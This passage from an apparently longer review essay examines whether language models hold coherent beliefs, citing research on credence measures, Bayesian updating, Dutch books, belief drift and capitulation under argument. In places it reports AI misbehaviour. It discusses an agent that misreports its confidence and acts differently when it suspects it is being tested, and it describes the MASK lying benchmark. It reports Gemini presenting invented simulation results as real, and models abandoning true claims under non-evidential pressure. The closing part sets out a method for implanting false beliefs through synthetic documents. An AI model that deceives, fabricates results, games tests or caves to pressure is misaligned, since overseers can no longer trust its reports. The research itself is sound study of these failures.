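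Smolin and Wilder estimated φ and the values of αⱼ and βⱼ from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, or inferred it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. The equations need to be simple because a single number could encode any behaviour if they were complicated enough. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions.

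The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the most capable models, z correctly ordered pairs of cases with different answers 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower, and the results broadly followed the models' ranking on a general capability index. The chance of a "yes" rose only loosely with z in weak models, but came close to a sharp threshold in strong ones. Predictions for the strongest models also stayed accurate in domains and for question styles that the researchers had left out when fitting the equations.

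For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking a strong model for a probability measures its latent belief fairly well. Once Smolin and Wilder accounted for z, the decisions of capable models added little information about the true outcome. This fits the idea that noise in single reports caused some of the sufficiency failures in the medical tasks, although the two studies used different models and measures. All the questions involved single decisions with two possible states of the world, which are much simpler than the work of an agent that spends hours on a program.

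### The same decision in three wordings

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in matched sets of three, and the three wordings in each set should lead to the same choice. One set uses a threshold of 33.3%. Its cost version needs only the rule for p* above: if missing a sick patient costs 2 and an unnecessary screening costs 1, the threshold for screening is 1 / (1 + 2), or 33.3%. Here is what each wording implies for kidney disease:

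| Wording | Credence of 0.4 | Credence of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | 40% is above the threshold, so screen | 30% is below it, so do not screen |
| Accept a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so decline |
| Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as an unnecessary screening | Not screening costs 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and screening costs 0.6, so screen | Not screening costs 0.6 and screening costs 0.7, so do not screen |

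A bet that wins r points or loses 1 has a threshold of t = 1 / (r + 1). The other sets used r = 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Weaker models responded differently to the three wordings. For example, they often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent medical decision. GPT-5.6 Terra showed almost no framing effects, and its thresholds came closest to those in its instructions. Smolin and Wilder do not call the weaker models irrational, since someone who dislikes risk might also avoid bets. They suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them directly as probabilities. The models still say "yes" more often as z rises, but the value of z at which they switch from "no" to "yes" depends on the wording.

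Small models can make decisions that contradict a probability they state in the same response. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes et al., 2026) tested six models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. In one case, the model must decide whether to offer support to a student who has passed none of their courses. Unnecessary support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of a dropout above about 9%. When the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

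The stated probabilities also moved by 0.16 to 0.24, beyond random variation, when the prompt mentioned costs and payoffs, although the evidence was the same. Reports that change with the stakes alone look more like acceptance than belief, or like confusion about the question. The researchers then trained the models to keep their original probabilities and act on them, which reduced the shift to between 0.02 and 0.12. Decisions also improved, but the models still got 16% to 43% of them wrong when the type of wording was new to them.

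### How much depends on the reasoning

Two runs of one model on the same case may reason differently and reach different credences. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without stating a probability. They then had the model continue each piece five times, stating a probability each time. This gave 750 answers for each model in each domain.

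About half of the variation among answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had continued. A larger version used all 16 prompts and 20 pieces of reasoning per case. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so runs of the same model have something in common. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same piece. Two instances of the coding agent could read the same test result, form different credences, and each act on its own.

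### Models that bet against their own forecasts

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They recorded each model's confidence in "yes", then told the model the market's probability and asked it to bet up to $100. A model that gives "yes" a higher probability than the market does should bet on "yes". How much it should bet depends on its goal, and the researchers tried two. Under a linear goal, every dollar counts the same, and the model should bet all its money. Under a logarithmic goal, each extra dollar counts for less, and the model should bet a share (p − m) / (1 − m) of its money, where p is its own probability and m is the market's.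 With p = 0.554 and m = 0.454, it should bet about $18.30.

Most of the seven models could do this for a fair coin, but not for real questions. Each model bet on the side that matched its stated confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Under the logarithmic goal, most models' bets were, on average, further from the correct amount than a bet of zero would have been.

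Part of the mismatch between the forecasts and the bets has innocent explanations. The market price is evidence, so a model that sees it might reasonably move towards it. That would explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side, because a forecaster who moves part of the way from 70% towards a market price of 45% is still above 45%. The model was also instructed to form its own estimate when betting, and the branching experiment suggests that reasoning a second time can produce a different number, possibly on the other side of the price. But each model mostly bet on the same sides when Pal and colleagues changed the goal it was supposed to pursue. If random variation explained everything, the bets should have varied too.

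Pal and colleagues found milder problems when a user told a model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend the answers it is more confident in. GPT-4o mostly did, scoring 0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence from its token probabilities, which means it gave up its most confident answers most readily. Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than token probabilities but agreed less well with what the models did. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which models gave informative confidence scores but kept answering when heavy penalties for mistakes made it better to abstain.

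Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and think both are probably true. The methods for measuring confidence may be poor, and the models may have no fixed inner confidence to measure. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest a third explanation, that the models were too weak. The market study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller or older models, while in the later study the newest and most capable models were the most coherent. Capability may not fully explain the difference, though, because the bets in the later study also had fixed payoffs and no market price to compare with. Repeating the market test with GPT-5.6 Terra would help separate these explanations. For now, it is reasonable to treat a strong model's stated probability as a useful guide to its choices on simple questions, and to check a weaker model's before relying on it.

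### What a passing model could still be hiding

Suppose the coding agent always exaggerates its confidence by the same rule, reporting 0.9 when its credence is 0.67, 0.95 when its credence is 0.8, and so on. Each report still contains all the information in the underlying credence and rises with it, so the agent can pass the tests for both sufficiency and monotonicity. An observer who doesn't know the agent's goals will see that it releases a fix only when it reports at least 0.9, and will conclude that it is very cautious. Yamin and colleagues accept that their test cannot rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated agent.

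Comparing the agent's reports with the outcomes would show that the reports were too high, but not whether the agent was dishonest or sincerely overconfident. Telling the agent which threshold to use helps more. If we tell it to release any fix that is at least 90% likely to work, and it reports a probability of 0.9 but holds the fix back, its choice contradicts its report. This method would not catch an agent that also acted on its exaggerated numbers whenever it suspected it was being tested. An interpretationist might say that such an agent has the beliefs it acts on, at least until it behaves differently.

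The difference matters because a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true. They put a model in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, such as writing a press statement for an organisation, and separately ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms. If the neutral answers agree with each other, they count as the model's belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" about the fact and cannot have lied. Honesty in this sense is different from accuracy. Among models from early 2025 and before, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to lie more.

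Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a prompt can change what a model believes instead of making it lie. A model that says one thing in a neutral context and the opposite under pressure may be honest both times, or it may be playing a part. Ren and colleagues try to avoid this problem by leaving out obvious role play and prompts that claim to contain new evidence, but Smith and colleagues suspect that for current models there may sometimes be no fact about which description is right. *Telling FIBS* (2026) partly addresses the problem by defining a knowing falsehood relative to the context just before the statement, but concedes that it is generally hard to say what a model believes.

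To find out whether the coding agent lied about the bug, we would therefore have to question it just before it wrote its report. We could make many copies of the session from that point and ask some for the probability that the fix works, others whether to remove the safeguard against double charges, and others whether to accept a bet on the fix. If nearly all of them behaved as if the fix were almost certain to work, the false report was probably an honest mistake. If they behaved as if it would probably fail, we would have evidence that the agent wrote something it believed to be false, but we would still need to show that the agent intended the developer to believe the report. If the copies disagreed, "the bug is fixed" may not have expressed a belief.

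## How models revise beliefs when evidence arrives

An agent's credences are of little use unless they change by the right amount when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the standard answer to how much they should change:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, such as "the fix works", and E is the evidence, such as "the test passed". P(H) is the prior, the agent's credence in H before it sees the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. P(H | E) is the posterior, the credence the agent should have in H after seeing the evidence.

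With the shop's figures, the prior is 0.5 and P(E) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The posterior is 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67, the same result we got earlier by counting edits.

Unlike AGM revision, Bayesian updating uses probabilities, and odds make it easier to combine several pieces of evidence. A credence of 0.67 means odds of 2 to 1 that the fix works. To update the odds, we multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the new evidence if the fix works divided by its probability if the fix doesn't work. Suppose a customer now complains of a double charge. If such a complaint has probability 0.4 when the bug remains and 0.05 when it is gone (some customers misread old statements), the likelihood ratio is 1/8. The odds fall to 1 to 4, which is a credence of 0.2. The agent would also end up at 0.2 if the complaint came before the test, provided that the complaint and the test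 result are independent once we know whether the fix works.

### Dutch books

Bayes' rule needs coherent credences, meaning credences that obey the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey's 1926 argument for coherence uses bets. Suppose the agent gives 0.6 to "the fix works" and 0.5 to "the fix doesn't work". If it treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay 0.60 for a ticket that returns 1 if the fix works and 0.50 for a ticket that returns 1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket wins, so the agent pays 1.10 and gets back 1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. If the two credences added up to less than 1, we could make the agent lose by buying the tickets from it instead.

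Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in forecasts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They tested three requirements, with ten sets of questions for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these answers in separate conversations:

| Requirement | Forecasts | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A statement and its negation add up to 1 | China will blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026; China will not | 35% and 88% |
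| A stricter claim is never more probable | Russia will control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026; at least 75% | 60% and 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | An India–Pakistan conflict will cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027; the death toll will reach four figures | 3% and 10% |

To exploit the second pair, we would sell Gemini a ticket on "at least 75%" for 0.80 and buy one from it on "at least 70%" for 0.60. Gemini would be down 0.20, and its ticket could win only if ours did too.

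When each question came in a new conversation, violation rates were above 50% for almost every combination of model and requirement. When related questions came in the same conversation, the model could read its earlier answers and make the next one fit, and the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the basic rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. Their counts may overstate the problem, because the study treated any mismatch as a violation and the models' answers were partly random.

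The results also depend on how researchers obtain the probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, on 480 statements and their negations. When the model wrote down its probabilities, the sum for each pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average and tended to be too high. When the researchers instead used the probability that the model's next token would be "yes", the average difference was 0.293 and the sums tended to be too low. In 196 pairs, this method favored "no" for both the statement and its negation. Newer models may do better, since Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 1 almost perfectly.

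### Models against an ideal Bayesian

A model can have coherent credences at every moment and still update them badly on evidence. Filbry and colleagues therefore gave models two tasks and compared the models with an ideal Bayesian, a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to the same evidence.

The first task was 20 Questions, in which the model had to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The correct likelihoods for every animal and question aren't known, so the ideal Bayesian used the model's own, such as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether a particular animal swims. The task therefore tested whether the model's conclusions agreed with its own separate judgements.

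The second task, ProteinWorld, had a correct answer defined outside the model. Each of its five worlds contained eight invented proteins with different typical values for eight attributes. The model chose among six experiments, received the results, and gave a probability for each protein. The prompt contained all the necessary distributions, and because the names were made up, the model could not rely on memory.

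In a smaller world with four equally probable proteins, an experiment measures one attribute at −1.47. The likelihood of this value is 0.354 for the protein Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. The posterior probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. With reasoning, it gave 0.967 and 0.033, which match the correct posterior.

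To measure such errors, Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(θ) × ln(p(θ) / q(θ))

Here p(θ) is the ideal Bayesian's probability for hypothesis θ, and q(θ) is the model's. The result is 0 if the two always agree, and it becomes very large if the model gives a probability near 0 to a hypothesis that is still quite probable. It is about 0.32 for Gemma's answer without reasoning.

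Filbry and colleagues tested five models without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 35B. All of them diverged from an ideal Bayesian after a few pieces of evidence. These errors also made them worse at finding the answer. An ideal Bayesian that chose its own questions and experiments ended up assigning the right answer a probability that was, on average, over 30 percentage points higher than any of the models did.

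The two Gemma 4 models and Qwen 3.6 also have a reasoning mode, which greatly improved their results. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero no matter how many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian. In 20 Questions, Gemma 4 31B's updates remained mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The models' mistakes in ProteinWorld usually came from arithmetic errors or from reaching their reasoning limit before they finished.

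In the hard version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on each other in complicated ways, and no simple formula gives the likelihoods. The standard solution is Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random examples and averages the results. Without a tool for running code, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, then reported invented results as though it had run one. It assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.261. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it assigned zero to that protein and to another whose correct probability was 0.162. Zero is especially bad because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no later evidence can raise it.

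When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples per protein, and all four of its probabilities were within 0.015 of the ideal Bayesian's. Across the full set of hard worlds, its divergence was close to zero. Some earlier systems, such as BED-LLM, use a model only to estimate likelihoods and calculate the update outside the model. In 20 Questions, the three newer models did about as well with reasoning and no outside calculation.

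These results show that current models can apply Bayes' rule when they have room to work through the calculation. The coding agent has a harder problem, because nobody tells it how often its test passes on wrong code.

### When the numbers come from the model itself

Suppose the agent thinks that wrong code passes the test 10% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives it a credence of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 0.91, that the code is correct. This credence is consistent with the agent's assumptions, but it is much too high.

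*LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem. The paper tests several ways for a model to take evidence into account and measures the "information processing gap", the deviation from a Bayesian update based on the model's own priors and likelihoods. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often performed better on the task, which suggests that the models' likelihoods or priors were wrong. In the shop's case, an agent that moved "a bit" after a pass, from 0.5 to 0.7, would be closer to the correct 0.67 than one that calculated 0.91.

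In Gupta, Corona and colleagues' *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, models broadly followed Bayes' rule as they saw the results of biased coin flips, and their errors came mainly from poor priors. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that people and models both reported posteriors that differed significantly from the ones their own priors and likelihoods implied.

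Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, asked whether larger models are more consistent. In one example, the text names either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare as the writer's favourite author, and the evidence x is that the writer prefers "social observers". For two such options, c₁ and c₂, they compared

expected update = ln(P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂))

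observed update = ln(P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)) − ln(P(c₁) / P(c₂))

Under Bayes' rule, the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between them. Imran and colleagues calculated it from 6,460 comparisons per model, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Falcon 3 families. The models had up to about 14 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. The coefficient rose with size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 for the largest Qwen model.

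Every model updated too little. A high correlation can hide this, because a model that always moved half as far as it should would still have a perfect coefficient of 1. The largest Qwen model's updates were typically about 0.48 times the expected size, so evidence that should multiply the odds by 8 multiplied them by only about 2.7.

In an earlier version of the paper, also called *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?* (2025), the researchers used a measure of error instead and found the opposite, that larger models were less coherent. Suppose a small model should move by 1 and moves by 0.3, while a large model should move by 10 and moves by 5. The large model makes 50% of the required change and the small model makes 30%, but the large model's error is 5 and the small model's is 0.7. Imran and colleagues suspect that error measures penalise models for more confident predictions.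 Neither measure alone shows whether a model updates well, and results from small pretrained models may not apply to current agents.

### Credences that drift without new evidence

A Bayesian agent cannot expect new evidence to raise its credence on average. If it did, it should have raised its credence already. Before the flaky test runs, the coding agent's credence in the fix is 0.5. There is a 75% chance that the test will pass and raise the credence to two-thirds, and a 25% chance that it will fail and lower the credence to zero. The expected credence after the test is 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. A sequence like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

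Researchers can test for this property without knowing the correct posterior. *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?* reported violations in simple artificial tasks. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used ordinary multiple-choice questions. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, adding each answer to its context, and recorded its probabilities for the options. These answers added no new information about the question, so the model's average probabilities should have stayed the same, but they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

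Kim and colleagues reduced the early drift by starting the prompt with a few answers that the model had given independently. They also fine-tuned models to keep their probabilities stable, which did not make their answers less accurate. But a martingale requires more than stable averages. A model that ignored all evidence would also pass the test, since its credence would never move. The test can therefore detect when a model treats its own output as new evidence, but not whether it responds properly to a customer's complaint.

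### Learning from an ideal Bayesian's guesses

If models update badly, developers may be able to train them to do it better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a game in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer. In each of five rounds, the model chooses one of three flights and then learns which one the customer preferred. It has to work out from these preferences how much the customer cares about departure time, duration, stops and price.

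After five rounds, an ideal Bayesian picked the customer's preferred flight from new sets of flights 81% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Llama 3 70B reached 58%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 51%, and human participants 47%. Most of the eight models hardly improved after the first round. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often rely on simple assumptions, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

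Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models in two ways. One version of each learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the customer wanted, and the other learned from the ideal Bayesian's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% before training, 61% after learning from the oracle, and 76% after learning from the Bayesian. The other two models showed the same pattern, and the skill carried over to hotel recommendations and online shopping.

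Models learn better from the Bayesian's guesses, even wrong ones, than from right answers, because each guess is always the best one that the evidence supports. The right answer in an early round depends on preferences that the customer has not yet revealed, so a model cannot learn to derive it from the evidence.

Asking the untrained models to reason step by step helped little in the flight game, although reasoning made a large difference in ProteinWorld. The models in the flight game were older, and they had to infer the customer's preferences without a list of probabilities. Current reasoning models may do better at the game without special training.

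### Inside the trained models

A model could imitate a Bayesian's recommendations without having anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was true of the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The version that learned from the Bayesian matched the ideal Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version that learned from correct answers.

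Linear probes could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both trained versions, though more accurately from the Bayesian-trained one. The researchers then altered these estimates by averaging the activations from 500 conversations that strongly indicated a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices, and mixing the result into the activations for other conversations. If a model relies on its estimate, its recommendation should change exactly when the ideal Bayesian's would. The Bayesian-trained version scored 77% on this test, where chance is 50%. The answer-trained version scored 52%, so it apparently made little use of its estimates. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, its internal state was fairly accurate but failed the requirement that the model use it.

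Tsvilodub and colleagues also swapped these average activations between the two versions. Giving the answer-trained version the Bayesian-trained version's activations raised its score from 52% to 61%. It still did worse than the Bayesian-trained version, so better beliefs explained only part of the difference.

In another test, the researchers used the preferences they had read from each version to calculate the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the ideal Bayesian by 2 percentage points for the Bayesian-trained version and 9 for the answer-trained version. The Bayesian-trained version was already making nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining mistakes came from errors in those beliefs. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same overall pattern.

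In an exploratory test of how the model arrives at these beliefs, the researchers blocked some of the paths by which information moves between tokens. Agreement fell from 84% to 68% when the model could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only pass a running result from one round to the next. So the model may rely more on forming a new belief from the whole conversation each time than on revising a stored one. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer either way, as long as all the evidence is still in the context.

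### Whether models ought to be coherent

All these tests measure models against a norm that may not apply to them. In *Are language models rational?*, Thomas Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the irrational from the arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break a norm of rationality, whereas a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only been pretrained is arational too. It is trained to match text that is full of contradictions, so a model that did this well would reproduce them. Training for truthfulness can change this by giving the model's internal states the aim of being true. Contradictory beliefs cannot all be true, so a model with this aim ought to avoid them.

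To extend the argument to degrees of belief, they define a model's credence in p by how it would answer the question "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

They then apply an argument that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The credences of 0.6 and 0.5 from the Dutch book score 0.41 if the fix works and 0.61 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score 0.405 and 0.605, so they are more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative that is more accurate, whichever statements turn out to be true. His argument is the best case for applying the norm to language models because it assumes only that a model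 aims at the truth, whereas the Dutch book assumes that the model cares about money.

Hofweber and colleagues do not think that Bayes' rule is yet a norm for language models. They argue that models have no perception, so it is unclear what their evidence would be, and that a model is not responding to reasons when developers edit its weights. These arguments are less convincing for an agent with tools, which can run a test and reason about the result.

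The best case against coherence norms is that training may not aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they believe rather than what is true, and a coding agent's training may reward code for passing its checks. Even in a model trained for truthfulness, a contradiction might be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of contradictory text. In related work, they trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control, and the model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms affect models, but we would also expect this result from a model that only matched its data.

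Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition of credence close to the token probabilities that Li and colleagues measured. Those probabilities erred in the opposite direction from the ones the same model wrote down. The definition allows for incoherent credences, but anyone who uses it has to explain why the token probabilities, rather than the written ones, represent what the model believes.

The case for the norm is strongest within a single conversation, where an agent can compare its answers and see its evidence. If each conversation is a separate believer, as Goldstein and Lederman hold, then two instances that give 0.6 to "the fix works" and 0.5 to "the fix doesn't work" disagree without either breaking a norm. A developer who uses both numbers in one decision still has to reconcile them first.

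## Whether a belief lasts, and what it belongs to

Suppose the coding agent says the bug is fixed, then says the opposite when the developer rephrases the question. The developer has learned almost nothing about what the agent will do next, so there is little reason to call the first answer a belief. This is why Schwitzgebel's definition of belief* requires dispositions that last until the system meets contrary evidence. But a belief that nothing could change would be no better. If the agent still says "fixed" after ten customers have sent in bank statements with double charges, its answer no longer depends on whether the bug is there.

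### A choice that nobody wrote down

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can keep to something it has supposedly decided. They used a version of the guessing game that Shanahan had discussed. One model had to secretly pick an item from a list of ten numbers, or of ten things such as animals. A second model tried to identify the item by asking questions. The first could answer only "yes" or "no", so it had no chance to state its choice.

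After every answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model for the index, from 0 to 9, of the item it had selected. The original game continued without this question, so the question could not influence later answers. The drift rate is the number of times the reported item changed divided by the number of turns, so six changes in 20 turns would give 30%. The researchers turned off random token choice except for some reasoning models, whose providers did not allow it.

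| Model | Drift, numbers | Drift, things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

The item changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's item changed in every game, yet a model that checked its answers found no contradictions among them. A polar bear and a panda both have white fur, so a model can switch from one to the other without giving a wrong answer.

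These models may never have chosen an item, rather than choosing one and then forgetting it. The activations from the start of the game stay the same as the conversation grows, so if the model had settled on an item then, every later answer could have drawn on it. Models can do something like this over short stretches of text. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A state for the word "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. In the guessing game, either no such state formed or later answers did not use it.

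For DeepSeek-v3.1, the first explanation looks more likely. The item it ranked highest among the ten changed in 38% of turns, but its probabilities for them changed little, with an average KL divergence of 0.09 from one turn to the next, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4o. We would expect this if several items were nearly tied for first place, which would mean the model had not chosen one.

Luo and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to keep its probabilities close to those it gave at the start. The drift rate fell from 37% to 14%, but the model's "yes" and "no" answers still contradicted each other in every game. The model had apparently learned to repeat an index without learning to answer questions consistently with it. Putting the chosen item into the context worked better.

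None of these models is current, and a secret choice is an unusual kind of belief because nothing outside the game makes one item the right answer. The drift is therefore little evidence of how stable a model's belief is that Paris is the capital of France. It is more relevant to a coding agent that begins to suspect a test is flaky. If the agent doesn't write the suspicion down or act on it, its later steps may show no trace of it.

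### Evidence and pressure

When a user objects, how far the agent should change its mind depends on how much more likely the objection is if the agent is wrong than if it is right. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.67 that its fix removed the bug, and the developer replies, "That doesn't look right to me." If developers say this 60% of the time when the bug remains and 20% of the time when it is gone, the likelihood ratio for the fix is 1/3. The odds that the fix worked fall from 2:1 to 2:3, which is a credence of 0.4, so the agent is right to withdraw its claim. If the developer just repeats the sentence, the agent learns little more. If the developer instead says, "You'd trust me if we were friends," which is equally likely whether or not the bug remains, the credence should stay at 0.67, and an agent that changes its answer is capitulating.

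In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested models with pressure of the second kind. They call a belief core if many other beliefs depend on it. You may be as certain of what you had for breakfast as you are that the Earth is round, but giving up the belief that the Earth is round would also mean giving up much of astronomy and navigation. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared such certainties to hinges, which have to stay in place for a door to turn. People tend to keep core beliefs even when they cannot answer an argument against them.

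The researchers chose five candidate beliefs: 2 + 2 = 4, the Earth is round, evolution is true, the Moon landings happened, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. In each conversation, the user asserted a false claim incompatible with one of these and tried 20 strategies in a row to persuade the model. Some appealed to friendship, while others questioned whether a language model can know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, or criticised the way it argued. None offered evidence about the claim itself. A model capitulated if it accepted the false claim or suspended judgement.

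All eight models from October 2025 gave up the claim, typically within three to eight turns. The researchers then tried eight newer models in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted appeals to friendship and would sooner fail the task than give up the claim, but they eventually gave it up too, mostly in response to arguments about their own nature. A model would first concede that its confidence was only a product of its training data, then apply this reasoning to facts about the world, and finally withdraw the claim. No model kept the belief while admitting that it could not answer the argument, which is what Sokol and colleagues expected a model to do with a core belief.

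Saying "The Earth is flat" is a poor response to the argument. If training makes a model's confidence in a round Earth worthless, it does the same to any confidence in a flat one, so the argument gives no reason to move towards either view. Suspending judgement is at least consistent with the argument. The researchers count both responses as capitulation, and a model fails at a given turn if it capitulates in even one of five runs. They also tested no people. Many first-year philosophy students will concede that they cannot prove they have hands, but they go on using them, which shows that they still believe they have them. A comparable check on the models would be to ask for the flight path from Santiago to Sydney straight after they capitulate, to see whether they still treat the Earth as round.

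Pressure can also build up over a long conversation. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who gradually steered Qwen 3 32B towards talking about its own experience until it said that it was conscious. Its activations moved steadily away from those typical of a helpful assistant. When the researchers kept the activations from moving too far, the claims disappeared. The model had received no new evidence about whether it was conscious, so its shift to claiming consciousness was not a justified revision.

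Training models to resist users more would not solve the whole problem. Sokol and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wilie and colleagues in which even large models did little better than chance on tasks that required revising a conclusion. The models sometimes changed their answers too readily and sometimes kept answers they should have changed. A test that only counts how often a model changes its answer would give a better score to a model that makes the second mistake.

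### Implanting a belief

Developers can also put a belief into a model's weights on purpose, which lets researchers study a belief whose origin they know. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used a method called synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.
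2. Have a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers.
3. Mix them with an equal number of ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict the next token in all of them. The web pages help to stop the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared the results with those from a persuasive system prompt (instructions placed at the start of the context) and from direct edits to the weights that store a fact. They measured the depth of each belief in three ways.

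Generality is whether the model uses the claim when a question doesn't mention it. For instance, the researchers asked models to write software for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run. Models that had learned the false claim from documents or read it in a prompt usually applied it, but models that had been edited directly did poorly.

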